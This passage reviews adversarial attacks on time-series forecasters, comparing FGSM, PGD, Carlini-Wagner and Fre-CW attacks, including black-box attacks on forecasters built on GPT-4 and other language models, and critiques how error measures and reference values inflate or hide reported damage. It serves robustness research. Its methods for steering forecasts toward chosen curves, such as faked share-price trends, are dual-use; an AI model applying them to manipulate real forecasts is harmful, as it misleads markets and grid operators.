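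Balda and colleagues arrive at the same two terms for regression models in general. They approximate the shift by $J\delta$, with $J$ again the matrix of slopes, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_\delta\; 2e^\top J\delta + \|J\delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves every case. FGSM follows the slope of the first term and ignores the second, which works well when the shift is small compared with the clean error.

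### Noise of the same size

Random noise raises the MSE too. If the shift it causes in the forecast is unrelated to the clean error and as likely to go up as down, the cross term averages to zero and $d_h^2$ remains. Any disturbance would therefore cause part of the damage from an attack, so a fair test compares the attack with random noise of equal size.

In theory, an attack should increase the error far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a forecaster predicts one value as a weighted sum of 96 readings, each with a weight of 0.05, and each reading can change by at most 0.1. FGSM changes every reading by 0.1 so that all the changes push the forecast in the same direction, which shifts it by 0.48. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.05. If the forecast is off by 1 before the attack, FGSM adds 1.19 to the squared error, while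 the noise adds 0.0024 on average.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, made this comparison for forecasters built on language models and for TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on time series. The forecasters read 96 values and predicted 48, and the perturbation was 2% of the dataset's mean value. On ETTh1, the benchmark of transformer readings, the errors were:

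| Forecaster | MSE clean | MSE noise | MSE attack | MAE clean | MAE noise | MAE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime, GPT-3.5 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.249 |
| LLMTime, GPT-4 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| LLMTime, LLaMa 2 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.091 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| LLMTime, Mistral | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| Time-LLM, GPT-2 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
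| TimeGPT | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |

With GPT-4, the attack raised the MSE by 0.012 and noise alone raised it by 0.005. The attack did more damage than noise in most rows, but the gap was far smaller than the several hundredfold difference in the linear example. On Time-LLM, noise raised the MSE more than the attack did, but raised the MAE less.

The design of the attack probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues treat the forecaster as a black box, so they have to estimate the gradient. They add a small random signal to the window, measure the change in the loss, and divide that change by the signal's value at each reading. The attack then uses only the signs of the results, which are the signs of the random signal, either all kept or all reversed. The perturbation is therefore close to random noise whose overall direction the attacker has picked, and it should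 have a modest advantage over noise.

The noise also moved the two measures in opposite directions. It raised the MSE and lowered the MAE with LLaMa 2, and did the reverse with Mistral. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but whether the noise counts as harmful to these forecasters depends on which measure is used.

### When MAE and MSE disagree

The disagreement starts with the gradients. For an input value $x_i$, they are

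$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MSE}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{H}\sum_{h} e_h\,\frac{\partial \hat y_h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{MAE}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \text{sign}(e_h)\,\frac{\partial \hat y_h}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the forecaster outputs a single number, the MAE and MSE gradients differ only by the positive factor $2|e|$, where $e$ is the forecast error. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it produces the same perturbation for both measures. With several outputs, the MSE gradient weights each step by its error, whereas the MAE gradient uses only the error's sign. If raising an input reading moves some forecast steps away from the truth and others towards it, the gradient for that reading can be positive under one measure and negative under the other.

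For example, suppose a two-step forecast has clean errors of 0.1 and 2.0, and raising one input by a small amount raises the first forecast by the same amount and lowers the second by 0.3 times that amount. The MAE gradient is $(1 - 0.3)/2 = 0.35$, so an attacker maximising MAE raises the input. The MSE gradient is $0.1 \times 1 - 2.0 \times 0.3 = -0.5$, so an attacker maximising MSE lowers it.

| Change in the input | Errors | MAE | MSE |
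|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.1$ | 0 and 2.03 | 1.015 | 2.060 |
| 0 | 0.1 and 2.0 | 1.050 | 2.005 |
| $+0.1$ | 0.2 and 1.97 | 1.085 | 1.960 |

Each attacker raises the error they target but lowers the other, so a researcher who maximised MAE and reported only MSE would conclude that the attack had failed.

When the attacker's goal is MAE, the gradient can also point the wrong way for larger budgets. Moving the input down by more than 0.1 takes the first forecast past its true value, and after that both errors grow. With a budget of 0.5, moving up gives an MAE of 1.225 and moving down gives 1.275. An attacker who follows the MAE gradient from the clean input moves up and misses the larger error. This can't happen with MSE when a linear forecaster has only one input to attack, because the $d_h^2$ terms are the same in both directions and the cross term alone determines which direction gives the larger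 error.

Wu and co-authors used MAE as the attacker's goal in *Small perturbations are enough* (2022). As Su and colleagues describe it, their Adversarial Time Series Generator (ATSG) is FGSM with MAE in place of MSE. Su and colleagues ran both attacks on four forecasters with full access to each model. The average rises in error were:

| Data | MSE, FGSM | MSE, ATSG | MAE, FGSM | MAE, ATSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
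| ETTh1 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Electricity | 8.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

On all three datasets, each attack did more damage by the measure it maximised. This also held when perturbations computed for one forecaster were used on another. The differences were small, at most one percentage point, and the choice of loss was not the only influence on the results, because Su and colleagues kept overlapping windows consistent by picking each reading's perturbation at random from those computed for the separate windows.

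MAE and MSE moved in opposite directions in one case, as in the two-step example. On the traffic data, ATSG raised the MAE of the forecaster SegRNN from 0.353 to 0.357 but lowered its MSE from 0.694 to 0.689.

### The missing answer

Someone who attacks an image classifier can usually find the right label by looking at the picture, whereas the values being forecast don't exist yet when the attack takes place. A researcher working with historical data has the "future" values on file, but someone who tampers with today's meter readings doesn't know tomorrow's demand.

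Su and colleagues give their attacker the true future values, even in black-box tests, where the attacker knows nothing about the target model's parameters. Liu and colleagues regard using the true future values as information leakage and rule it out.

How much the attacker loses by not knowing the future depends on the size of the shift. If the attacker can shift the forecast by $d$ or by $-d$ and has to pick at random, the cross term cancels on average. The expected squared error at that step rises by only $d^2$. The expected absolute error is

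$$\tfrac12\big(|e+d| + |e-d|\big) = \max(|e|, |d|),$$

so it doesn't rise at all unless the shift is larger than the clean error. With a clean error of 0.5 and a shift of 0.2, an informed attacker raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49 and the absolute error from 0.5 to 0.7. An attacker who guesses raises the squared error to 0.29 on average and leaves the average absolute error at 0.5.

When an attack adds only a few per cent to the error, most of the damage may therefore come from knowing the true future values, so results like those of Su and colleagues could overstate what a live attacker would achieve. The direction of the shift hardly matters when the attack moves the forecast by much more than the clean error. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* reports errors up to 50 times the clean error for TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, and an attacker who can cause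 errors that large has little need to know the true values.

An attacker may also guess better than chance. Someone with a more accurate forecaster than the victim's could use its forecast in place of the true values. Jiao and co-authors, whose method Su and colleagues include in their comparison, train one simple classifier to choose which windows to attack and another to predict whether to push the forecast up or down. FGSM then raises or lowers the forecast, so the attack needs no reference values. On ETTh1 this raised the average MSE by 0.8%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary FGSM. Part of that gap probably comes from ordinary FGSM's access to the true future values, but the two attacks also differ in which windows they alter and what they maximise.

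### Using the clean forecast as the reference

The most obvious substitute for the missing true values is the model's own forecast on unaltered input. The attacker can obtain it with one query, and it is close to the true values if the model is accurate. The same approach works well for classifiers, because the predicted label is usually right and the cross-entropy for that label still has a slope. If the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, the loss rises at a rate of 0.1 as the logit of that class falls. The slope is zero only if the probability is exactly 1.

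With MSE the slope vanishes every time. The loss is the squared distance between the forecast and itself, so it starts at zero, its lowest possible value. Its gradient is

$$\frac{2}{H}J^\top\big(f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x)\big) = 0.$$

When MSE replaces cross-entropy and the clean forecast replaces the label, the error at the clean input is zero, and so is the gradient. FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry, so its perturbation is also zero. BIM starts at the same point and never moves. MAE doesn't solve the problem, because it has a kink where the error is zero, and common software assigns a slope of zero there.

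Balda and colleagues point out this failure and avoid it by starting from a random point inside the budget, as in PGD. After a small random perturbation $\tilde\delta$, the forecast has moved by about $J\tilde\delta$, and the gradient is proportional to $J^\top J\tilde\delta$. Following the gradient pushes the forecast further in the direction it has already moved. For a single output, the random start therefore determines whether the forecast goes up or down. In the three-weight example of the previous section, that direction would determine whether a budget of 0.3 nearly doubled the error or almost removed it.

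The attacker can also use the Jacobian $J$ of the forecast with respect to the input instead of the gradient of the loss. If the error is measured against the clean forecast, the cross term drops out and the attacker maximises $\|J\delta\|_2^2$. For a Euclidean budget, the solution is the input direction to which the forecast is most sensitive, scaled to length $\varepsilon$. Either sign works equally well, because the objective does not depend on the true values.

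For a maximum-norm budget the exact problem is again NP-hard, and Balda and colleagues use a greedy approximation. They start with the input that has the largest effect on the output and raise it by $\varepsilon$. They then take the other inputs in order of their effect and raise or lower each by $\varepsilon$, whichever makes the combined effect so far larger. Suppose raising one reading by 1 changes a two-step forecast by $(1, -0.3)$, and raising another by 1 changes it by $(0.2, 0.8)$. The two effects point slightly against each other, so the method raises the first reading and lowers the second. The combined effect is $(0.8, -1.1)$, with a squared length of 1.85, whereas raising both would give $(1.2, 0.5)$, with a squared length of 1.69.

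The method's drawback is the memory needed to store the matrix $J$, which has one entry for every pair of input and output values. Balda and colleagues calculate that $J$ would have about $8 \cdot 10^{11}$ entries for a model that maps one colour image of 680 by 480 pixels to another. For a forecaster with one variable and a window and horizon of 96, $J$ has only 9,216 entries, so the method is far more practical for forecasting than for large images.

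Published attacks differ in what they use as the reference:

| Work | Reference for the attack |
|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | the true future values |
| Balda and colleagues | the model's output on unaltered input, where the true answer is unknown |
| *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* | the clean forecast when untargeted, an altered copy of it when targeted |
| Yoon and colleagues | the clean forecast at selected steps, or values chosen by the attacker |
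| Liu and colleagues | the clean forecast in their first formulation, white noise in the attack itself |
| Feng and colleagues | a target sequence |

When the target differs from the clean forecast, the error is nonzero at the start of the attack, which normally gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues get this side benefit by using white noise as the target instead of the clean forecast.

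*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* runs PGD with a loss measured against the clean forecast and mentions no random start. As printed, its update rule would never move from a zero perturbation, because the loss is flat there. The reported errors are large, so the search did move, and the software must have differed from the printed rule, perhaps by including a random start. The study also uses SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one change at a time and keeps it if the loss rises. SimBA can leave the flat starting point because almost any change that moves the forecast away from the clean one raises the loss.

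### Absolute error and percentages

After the attack, a researcher can measure the damage against the true values, even if the attacker never saw them. The numbers depend heavily on how the researcher reports them.

An absolute rise in error depends on the scale of the data, and for MSE on the square of that scale. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a rise of 0.1 in the standardised MSE is 2.5 square degrees. A percentage avoids the problem of units. Su and colleagues report

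$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{error under attack} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}} \times 100\%,$$

alongside the absolute errors. But this figure depends as much on the clean error as on the attack. If an attack raises the MAE by 0.1, the degradation is 100% for a forecaster with a clean MAE of 0.1 and 10% for one with a clean MAE of 1. The accurate forecaster looks ten times as fragile, though its error under attack is still far lower.

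The study of pretrained forecasters uses nearly the same ratio, without the factor of 100, and calls it relative error deviation. It calculates the ratio from the NMAE, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The study acknowledges that the ratio can overstate an attack when the clean error is very low, and its figures for TimesFM under PGD show how large the overstatement can be.

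| Data | Clean NMAE | Relative error deviation | Approximate rise in NMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| US births | 0.02 | 30.28 | 0.6 |
| Cloud operations (BizITObs-L2C) | 0.91 | 14.59 | 13 |

The attack on births did twice as much damage as the attack on the cloud data when measured by the ratio, but only about a twentieth as much when measured in NMAE. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is only as precise as the rounded clean errors, but rounding can't explain a gap this large.

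Comparisons between models can reverse in the same way. On weather data under SimBA, the ratio is 0.19 for the forecaster Chronos and 0.13 for Moirai. Their clean NMAEs were 0.05 and 0.21, so the absolute error rose by about 0.01 for Chronos and 0.03 for Moirai. The study also reports curves of absolute error against budget, which avoid this problem.

Forecast length matters for the same reason. By the ratio, most of the models in the study were more vulnerable on short forecasts. The study suggests that this is because longer forecasts have higher clean errors, so the same damage is a smaller share of the clean error. If that is right, the result is little evidence that short forecasts are easier to attack.

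The study's printed algorithm uses the clean forecast as the reference for both the attack and this ratio. The clean error would then be zero, and the ratio's denominator would be only a tiny constant. The reported results must use the true values instead, because one of them is $-0.01$. A negative ratio means the attack reduced the error, which is impossible if the clean error is already zero.

A weakness of NMAE is that it depends on where the scale has its zero. An average error of 2 degrees on temperatures that average 5 degrees Celsius gives an NMAE of 0.4. In kelvin, the same temperatures average about 278, so the NMAE falls to 0.007. The percentage rise in MAE is the same on both scales.

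### Comparing a rise in MSE with a rise in MAE

Percentage rises in MSE and MAE aren't directly comparable. If an attack makes every error 5% larger, the MAE rises by 5% and the MSE by 10.25%. A reader might therefore expect the percentage rise in MSE to be about twice the rise in MAE.

That rule holds only when errors grow in proportion. If the attack adds the same small amount $a$ to the size of every error, the MAE rises by $a$ and the MSE by about $2a \cdot \text{MAE}$. The MSE percentage divided by the MAE percentage is then

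$$\frac{2\,\text{MAE}^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

This ratio is small when a few large errors make up most of the MSE. For the average clean errors that Su and colleagues report, the formula gives 0.87 on ETTh1 and 0.40 on the traffic data. In their FGSM results, the ratio of the MSE rise to the MAE rise lies between these values and 2. It is about 1.6 on ETTh1, where the MSE rose by 6.1% and the MAE by 3.9%, and about 0.9 on the traffic data, where they rose by 3.1% and 3.3%.

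Taking the square root of the MSE puts it on the same scale as the MAE, so a 6.1% rise in MSE becomes a 3.0% rise in its root. This keeps an attack from looking twice as strong just because the researcher reported squared errors. The root still gives large errors more weight than the MAE does.

### What an average hides

MAE and MSE both average over the forecast horizon, so they can hide a large error at a single step. Suppose a 96-step forecast has an absolute error of 0.5 at every step. One attack adds 2 to the error at the evening peak and leaves the other 95 steps unchanged. Another adds about 0.02 to the error at every step, which raises MAE by the same amount.

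| | MAE | Rise in MAE | MSE | Rise in MSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast | 0.500 | | 0.250 | | 0.50 |
| Spread over all steps | 0.521 | 4.2% | 0.271 | 8.5% | 0.52 |
| Peak only | 0.521 | 4.2% | 0.313 | 25% | 2.50 |

The two attacks produce the same MAE. Their MSE differs, but a 25% rise gives little sign that one forecast value is now wrong by five times the usual amount. Reporting the largest error, or the error at the hours for which people use the forecast, would show this directly.

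The choice of which steps to average over matters most for attacks that concentrate on part of the forecast. Yoon and colleagues let the attacker select a set of forecast steps and push the expected values there as far as possible from the clean forecast. Averaging the error over the whole horizon would dilute the effect of such an attack, but averaging over only the selected steps would not show whether the rest of the forecast is still good. The choice also matters for attacks made only at certain times. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors up to 2.42 times as high from attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps, and the meaning of that figure depends on whether the average covers every step or only the attacked ones.

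Averages over windows behave similarly. If 100 windows each have a clean MSE of 0.4, raising every window's MSE by 0.04 and raising a single window's MSE by 4 both increase the average by 10%. In the first case no user would notice much, but in the second one user gets a disastrous forecast.

### Error measures and the attack success rate

For classifiers, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs whose label the attack changes. Each image counts once, so a few extreme cases don't dominate the rate. A rate of 40% means the attack fooled the model on 40 out of 100 images, but readers can't tell from an average rise of 10% in MSE how many forecasts the attack spoiled.

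Some forecasting papers still call attacks successful. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which tests a detector for attacks on energy forecasters built on language models, judges attacks by MAE, MSE and $R^2$, and doesn't count an attack as successful if the deviation is only "marginal". On a given set of forecasts, $R^2$ falls exactly when the MSE rises, so it isn't an independent measure of damage. It equals 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the true values, and an attack on the input doesn't change those values.

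Defining "marginal" with a numerical limit would give forecasting its own success rate, the share of windows whose error exceeds that limit. In the example of 100 windows, an MSE limit of 1 gives a success rate of 0% for the attack that spreads its damage and 1% for the one that ruins a single forecast. The rate therefore distinguishes two attacks with the same average error. But it doesn't measure how far an error exceeds the limit, so an MSE of 1.1 counts the same as one of 100. If a paper reports each window's error before and after the attack, readers can calculate both the average and the success rate for any limit they choose.

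## Attacks that aim at a chosen forecast

An attacker who only maximises the MSE cannot choose the resulting forecast. It may be too high, too low or so absurd that its user becomes suspicious. Someone who wants to profit from a power market or a share price needs a particular error, such as a forecast that is too low for one evening.

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs the class the attacker chose from a fixed list. A forecasting model has no such list, and a 96-step forecast will almost never match a chosen curve exactly. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* that the usual definition of a targeted attack doesn't apply to forecasting.

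Some forecast curves are also impossible to produce. Suppose a forecaster computes two future steps from a single reading, with weights 1 and 0.8. Any change to the reading moves both steps in the same direction, so no perturbation can raise one and lower the other. A targeted attack on a forecaster therefore tries to get close to the target, and the researcher has to choose the target and the measure of closeness.

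### Direction, amplitude and timing

Govindarajulu and colleagues propose three kinds of target. A directional attack shifts the forecast up or down by aiming at

$$y' = \hat y + \alpha|\hat y|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's forecast on unaltered input and $\alpha$ is 1 or $-1$. For positive forecasts, these targets are twice the clean forecast and zero. An amplitude attack keeps the forecast within a threshold, for example to hide a peak in demand. A temporal attack does either of these things, but only between two chosen times.

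FGSM and PGD aim for such targets by changing the input against the gradient of the forecast's distance to the target. Govindarajulu and colleagues tested this on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which predicted Google's share price or a household's power use one step ahead from five readings. Each forecast has one step, so a temporal attack here alters only selected forecasts. With changes to the normalised data limited to 0.1, the directional attack moved the whole series of share-price forecasts upwards.

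FGSM failed at amplitude targets because it uses its full budget in one step, however close the target is. It pushed the forecasts well below the threshold. In the earlier three-weight example, the forecast is 10.5 and a budget of 0.3 can move it by up to 0.48. If the attacker wants a forecast of 10.4, FGSM overshoots to 10.02, while PGD can approach 10.4 in small steps.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect than untargeted ones. They compare forecast errors with and without an attack using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For PGD on the share price, the statistic was 0.959 for the untargeted attack, 0.676 for the upward attack, and 0.137 for an upward attack limited to 50 days. The last figure is low mainly because the attack changed only 50 of about 250 errors,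 which can't raise the statistic much above 0.2. The test also requires the true values, so a victim could run it only once those values are known.

### A statistic of a probabilistic forecast

Some forecasters output a probability distribution for the next value, draw a value from it, feed that value back in and repeat. Thousands of such runs give a sample of possible futures, from which a user computes a statistic such as the expected return on a share. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, let the attacker choose the statistic $\chi$ and a target value $t$ for it. The attack minimises

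$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)],\, t\big),$$

where $\phi$ measures the distance between the expected statistic and the target. Dang-Nhu and colleagues run the attack with several values of $c$ and choose one that keeps the perturbation within the budget. This is the Carlini-Wagner sum with a distance in place of the classification term. Five years later, Feng and colleagues still described such methods as unexplored in forecasting.

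The gradient is hard to compute because the attacker estimates the expectation from random draws whose distribution depends on the input. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each draw as $y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and $\eta_i$ is random noise that doesn't depend on the input. With the noise held fixed, each sampled future is an ordinary function of the input, so backpropagation works as usual.

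The attack was tested on a forecaster that reads 241 daily share prices and predicts the next ten. The trading rule is to buy if the whole 95% confidence interval for the expected return lies above a threshold $\tau$, and to sell if it lies below. To force a "buy", the attacker aims at $\tau + 0.03$. The interval is about 0.01 wide, so hitting this target puts all of it above the threshold. An attack succeeds if it produces the intended decision, so its success rate can be measured as it would be for a classifier. With a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded in 16% more cases than one using an older way of estimating the gradient. The budget is the Euclidean norm of the relative price changes, so 0.1 is enough to change every price by about 0.64%.

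On electricity data, the attack aimed at the forecast for the 18th hour ahead. The target was 50% above or below the model's own forecast, so the attacker didn't need to know the future. With a budget of 1.0, the forecast fell by at least 20% in 70% of the windows. If the budget uses the same relative norm as for the share prices, it allows a sizeable change of about 7.7% to each of the 168 readings.

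Their attack on a trading strategy did require knowing the shares' future returns. They built each target forecast from the share's actual later return, so as to swap the best and worst shares in the forecaster's ranking.

### Target curves and bands for wind power

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich et al., 2023) used PGD to push whole forecasts toward a chosen curve. It tested the attacks on two kinds of forecaster. LSTMs predicted the output of single wind farms for the next eight hours from past output and predicted wind speeds. Convolutional networks, of the kind used for images, predicted the output of all Germany from maps of predicted wind speed. The attacks altered only the predicted wind speeds and aimed for a rising, falling, constant or zigzag curve. The zigzag was included to test how freely an attacker could shape the forecast.

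Heinrich and co-authors measure two kinds of robustness, because an attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast. Their performance robustness score (PRS) compares errors against the true values $y$, and their deformation robustness score (DRS) compares distances to the target $y'$:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\!\Big(e^{\,1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},\, y)}{\text{RMSE}(\hat y,\, y)}},\, 1\Big), \qquad \text{DRS} = \min\!\Big(e^{\,1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\hat y,\, y')}{\text{RMSE}(\hat y_{adv},\, y')}},\, 1\Big).$$

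RMSE is the square root of the MSE, $\hat y$ is the clean forecast and $\hat y_{adv}$ is the forecast under attack. The formulas here omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An attack that doubles the error gives a PRS of 0.37, and one that halves the forecast's distance to the target gives a DRS of 0.37. A PRS of 1 means the attack did not increase the error, and a DRS of 1 means it did not bring the forecast closer to the target.

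The total adversarial robustness score (TARS) is the harmonic mean of the two when they have equal weight. A forecaster with a PRS of 0.9 and a DRS of 0.1 gets a TARS of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. The results for a budget of 0.15 on standardised wind speeds, with RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity, were:

| Forecaster | Clean RMSE | Random noise | Untargeted PGD | TARS, four target curves |
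|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| All Germany | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The attacker could make the German forecast follow almost any curve, including the zigzag. In a wind-farm example from Heinrich and co-authors, the forecast closely matched the target only at a budget of 3.0. That is a change of about 10 metres per second, enough to turn a breeze into a gale, since 0.15 corresponds to about 0.5 metres per second.

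They suspect that the number of inputs explains the contrast. Each hour of the German forecast uses five maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds, while the forecast for a wind farm uses one predicted speed per hour. This fits the linear argument behind FGSM, in which many small changes add up. But the two networks also differ in design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

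The budget also helps answer Nguyen and Raff's objection that a good forecast ought to change when its input does. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never alter the output by more than 10% of rated power. If the German forecaster stayed within this limit, its RMSE under attack would be at most about 15%, which is the 5% it has without an attack plus 10%. Its actual RMSE under attack was 46%, which is strong evidence of a defect. The wind-farm forecasters stayed well below their corresponding limit of about 23%.

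Heinrich and co-authors also study "semi-targeted" attacks, which make the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping it within a chosen band. PGD maximises the error, measured against the true values, minus 1,000 times a penalty for leaving the band. They used four bands, each covering a quarter of the range from zero to full capacity.

A band gives a yes-or-no criterion, which is whether the forecast lies inside it. The DRS for bands instead replaces the distance to the target with the distance to the band. If the clean forecast already lies inside the band, the formula gives 1, which means a failed attack, even though the forecast may be exactly where the attacker wanted it. Low wind output is common, so clean forecasts would often lie in the lowest band already. This may explain why the German forecaster had a DRS of 0.59 for that band and at most 0.18 for the others.

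### Slopes in share-price forecasts

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate research project, objects to target curves on practical grounds. Drawing a new curve for every window is unrealistic, and shifting the forecast up or down leaves its trend unchanged, although the trend is what a share buyer cares about. He puts the trend into the loss instead:

$$\text{loss} = c\,e^{-t\,d\,m},$$

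where $m$ is the slope of the forecast, $t$ is 1 for a rising trend or $-1$ for a falling one, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. One version of the attack takes the slope between the first and last forecast values, and the other uses the line of best fit. Neither needs a target curve or the true future.

The attacked model was N-HiTS, a neural forecaster that takes 100 days of prices and predicts the next 20. An attack could change each price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

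| Attack | MAE | Endpoint slope | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| BIM, maximising MAE | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Endpoint slope, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| Best-fit slope, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
| Best-fit slope, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | $-0.0050$ |

BIM raised the MAE by 57% but barely changed either slope. The upward endpoint attack doubled the endpoint slope and raised the MAE by only 5%. Ranking the attacks by MAE would put BIM ahead of the endpoint attack, even though the endpoint attack is better for an attacker who wants to fake a rising share.

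The slopes come from a 200-day series that Luszczynski assembled by averaging overlapping 20-day forecasts. No user would receive that series as one forecast, so the doubling doesn't show how steep a single 20-day forecast would look to a buyer.

### Fre-CW

Feng and colleagues return to full target curves. Their adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, with the MSE to the target curve in place of the term that enforces a wrong label, minimises

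$$L_{\text{time}} = \|\delta\|_2 + \text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y'\big).$$

Clipping after each optimisation step enforces the budget, so the attacker no longer needs to search for the constant $c$.

The printed loss probably differs from the one their software minimised. With no perturbation, the printed loss equals the MSE between the clean forecast and the target, which averaged 0.300 for one of their forecasters on ETTm1. Any perturbation with a Euclidean norm above 0.300 would therefore increase the loss, however well the forecast matched the target. Changing each of 96 readings by the permitted 0.25 gives a norm of 2.45, so the size penalty would limit the attack to a small part of its budget. Larger budgets nevertheless improved their results, which suggests that the penalty had less weight in practice.

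Fre-CW, short for frequency-enhanced Carlini-Wagner, adds a second loss. The discrete Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. Slow waves describe trends and daily cycles, and fast waves describe abrupt changes. Forecasters tend to learn the slow patterns and neglect the fast ones, and Feng and colleagues take this as a reason to optimise the attack by frequency too. The added loss is

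$$L_{\text{freq}} = |\mathcal F(x+\delta) - \mathcal F(x)| + |\mathcal F(f_\theta(x+\delta)) - \mathcal F(y')|.$$

The first term keeps the altered window's frequencies close to the original's, and the second brings the forecast's frequencies close to the target's. This is the version in the paper's algorithm. Another equation in the paper uses the clean forecast instead of $y'$, which would pull the altered forecast back toward the clean one. The full loss is $\alpha L_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{time}}$, where $\alpha$ is now a weight between 0 and 1.

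Feng and colleagues use absolute differences because slow waves usually have much larger coefficients than fast ones. If a slow wave is off by 10 and a fast wave by 1, squaring gives them weights of 100 and 1, so the fast wave has little effect on the optimisation. Before any rescaling of the coefficients, a squared frequency loss on the forecast would also just repeat the MSE. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared differences between two sequences is the same in time and in frequency, apart from a constant factor.

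They attacked PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a simple linear model, on six datasets with a horizon of 96 steps. The budget was 0.25 on normalised data, and both Carlini-Wagner variants ran for up to 100 iterations. The target was the true future plus 10% of its absolute value, $y' = y + 0.1|y|$. For PatchTST, the mean absolute distance between forecast and target was:

| Data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Adapted Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
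|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| ETTm2 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Fre-CW came closest to the target on every dataset, for DLinear too. On ETTm1, most of its advantage over PGD came from the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, which cut the distance by 0.052, and the frequency loss cut it by a further 0.012. The comparison with PGD may be uneven, because Feng and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ for Fre-CW but don't give the number of PGD steps.

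They also ran untargeted versions against PatchTST on two datasets, and here they report the error against the true values.

| Data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Adapted Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.405 | 0.517 | 0.531 | 0.490 | 0.498 |
| ETTh2 | 0.336 | 0.488 | 0.514 | 0.534 | 0.552 |

Both new attacks outperformed the older ones on ETTh2, but on ETTh1 even single-step FGSM did more damage than either. These results only partly support Feng and colleagues' claim that both new attacks outperform the older ones.

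### Closer to the target, and closer to the truth

The results for the targeted attacks give only the forecast's distance to the target, which lies very close to the true future. Suppose the true value is 2, so the target is 2.2, and the clean forecast is 1.5. An attack that raises the forecast to 1.9 cuts the distance to the target from 0.7 to 0.3, but it also cuts the forecast's error from 0.5 to 0.1.

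The triangle inequality limits how much harm such an attack can do on average:

$$\text{MAE}(\hat y_{adv}, y) \;\le\; \text{MAE}(\hat y_{adv}, y') + \text{MAE}(y', y).$$

The last term is 0.1 times the mean absolute true value, $m$, which Feng and colleagues don't report. If the normalised values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $m$ is about 0.8, and the target is about 0.08 from the true value on average.

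On ETTh2, Fre-CW therefore left PatchTST with an error of at most $0.250 + 0.08 = 0.330$. The clean error was 0.336, so the attack made the forecast at least slightly more accurate. The reverse inequality gives a lower bound of 0.170, so the improvement may have been large. On ETTm1, the attacked error is at most 0.278 and the clean error is at least $0.358 - 0.08 = 0.278$, so the attack can't have raised the error. On ETTh1, the upper bound is 0.420 and the clean error is 0.405, so the attack may have raised the error slightly.

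These conclusions depend on $m$, which could be larger if the test data have drifted from the training data. With $m = 1.5$, the limit on ETTh2 would be 0.400 and the attack could have done some harm. That limit would still be far below the 0.552 of the untargeted version.

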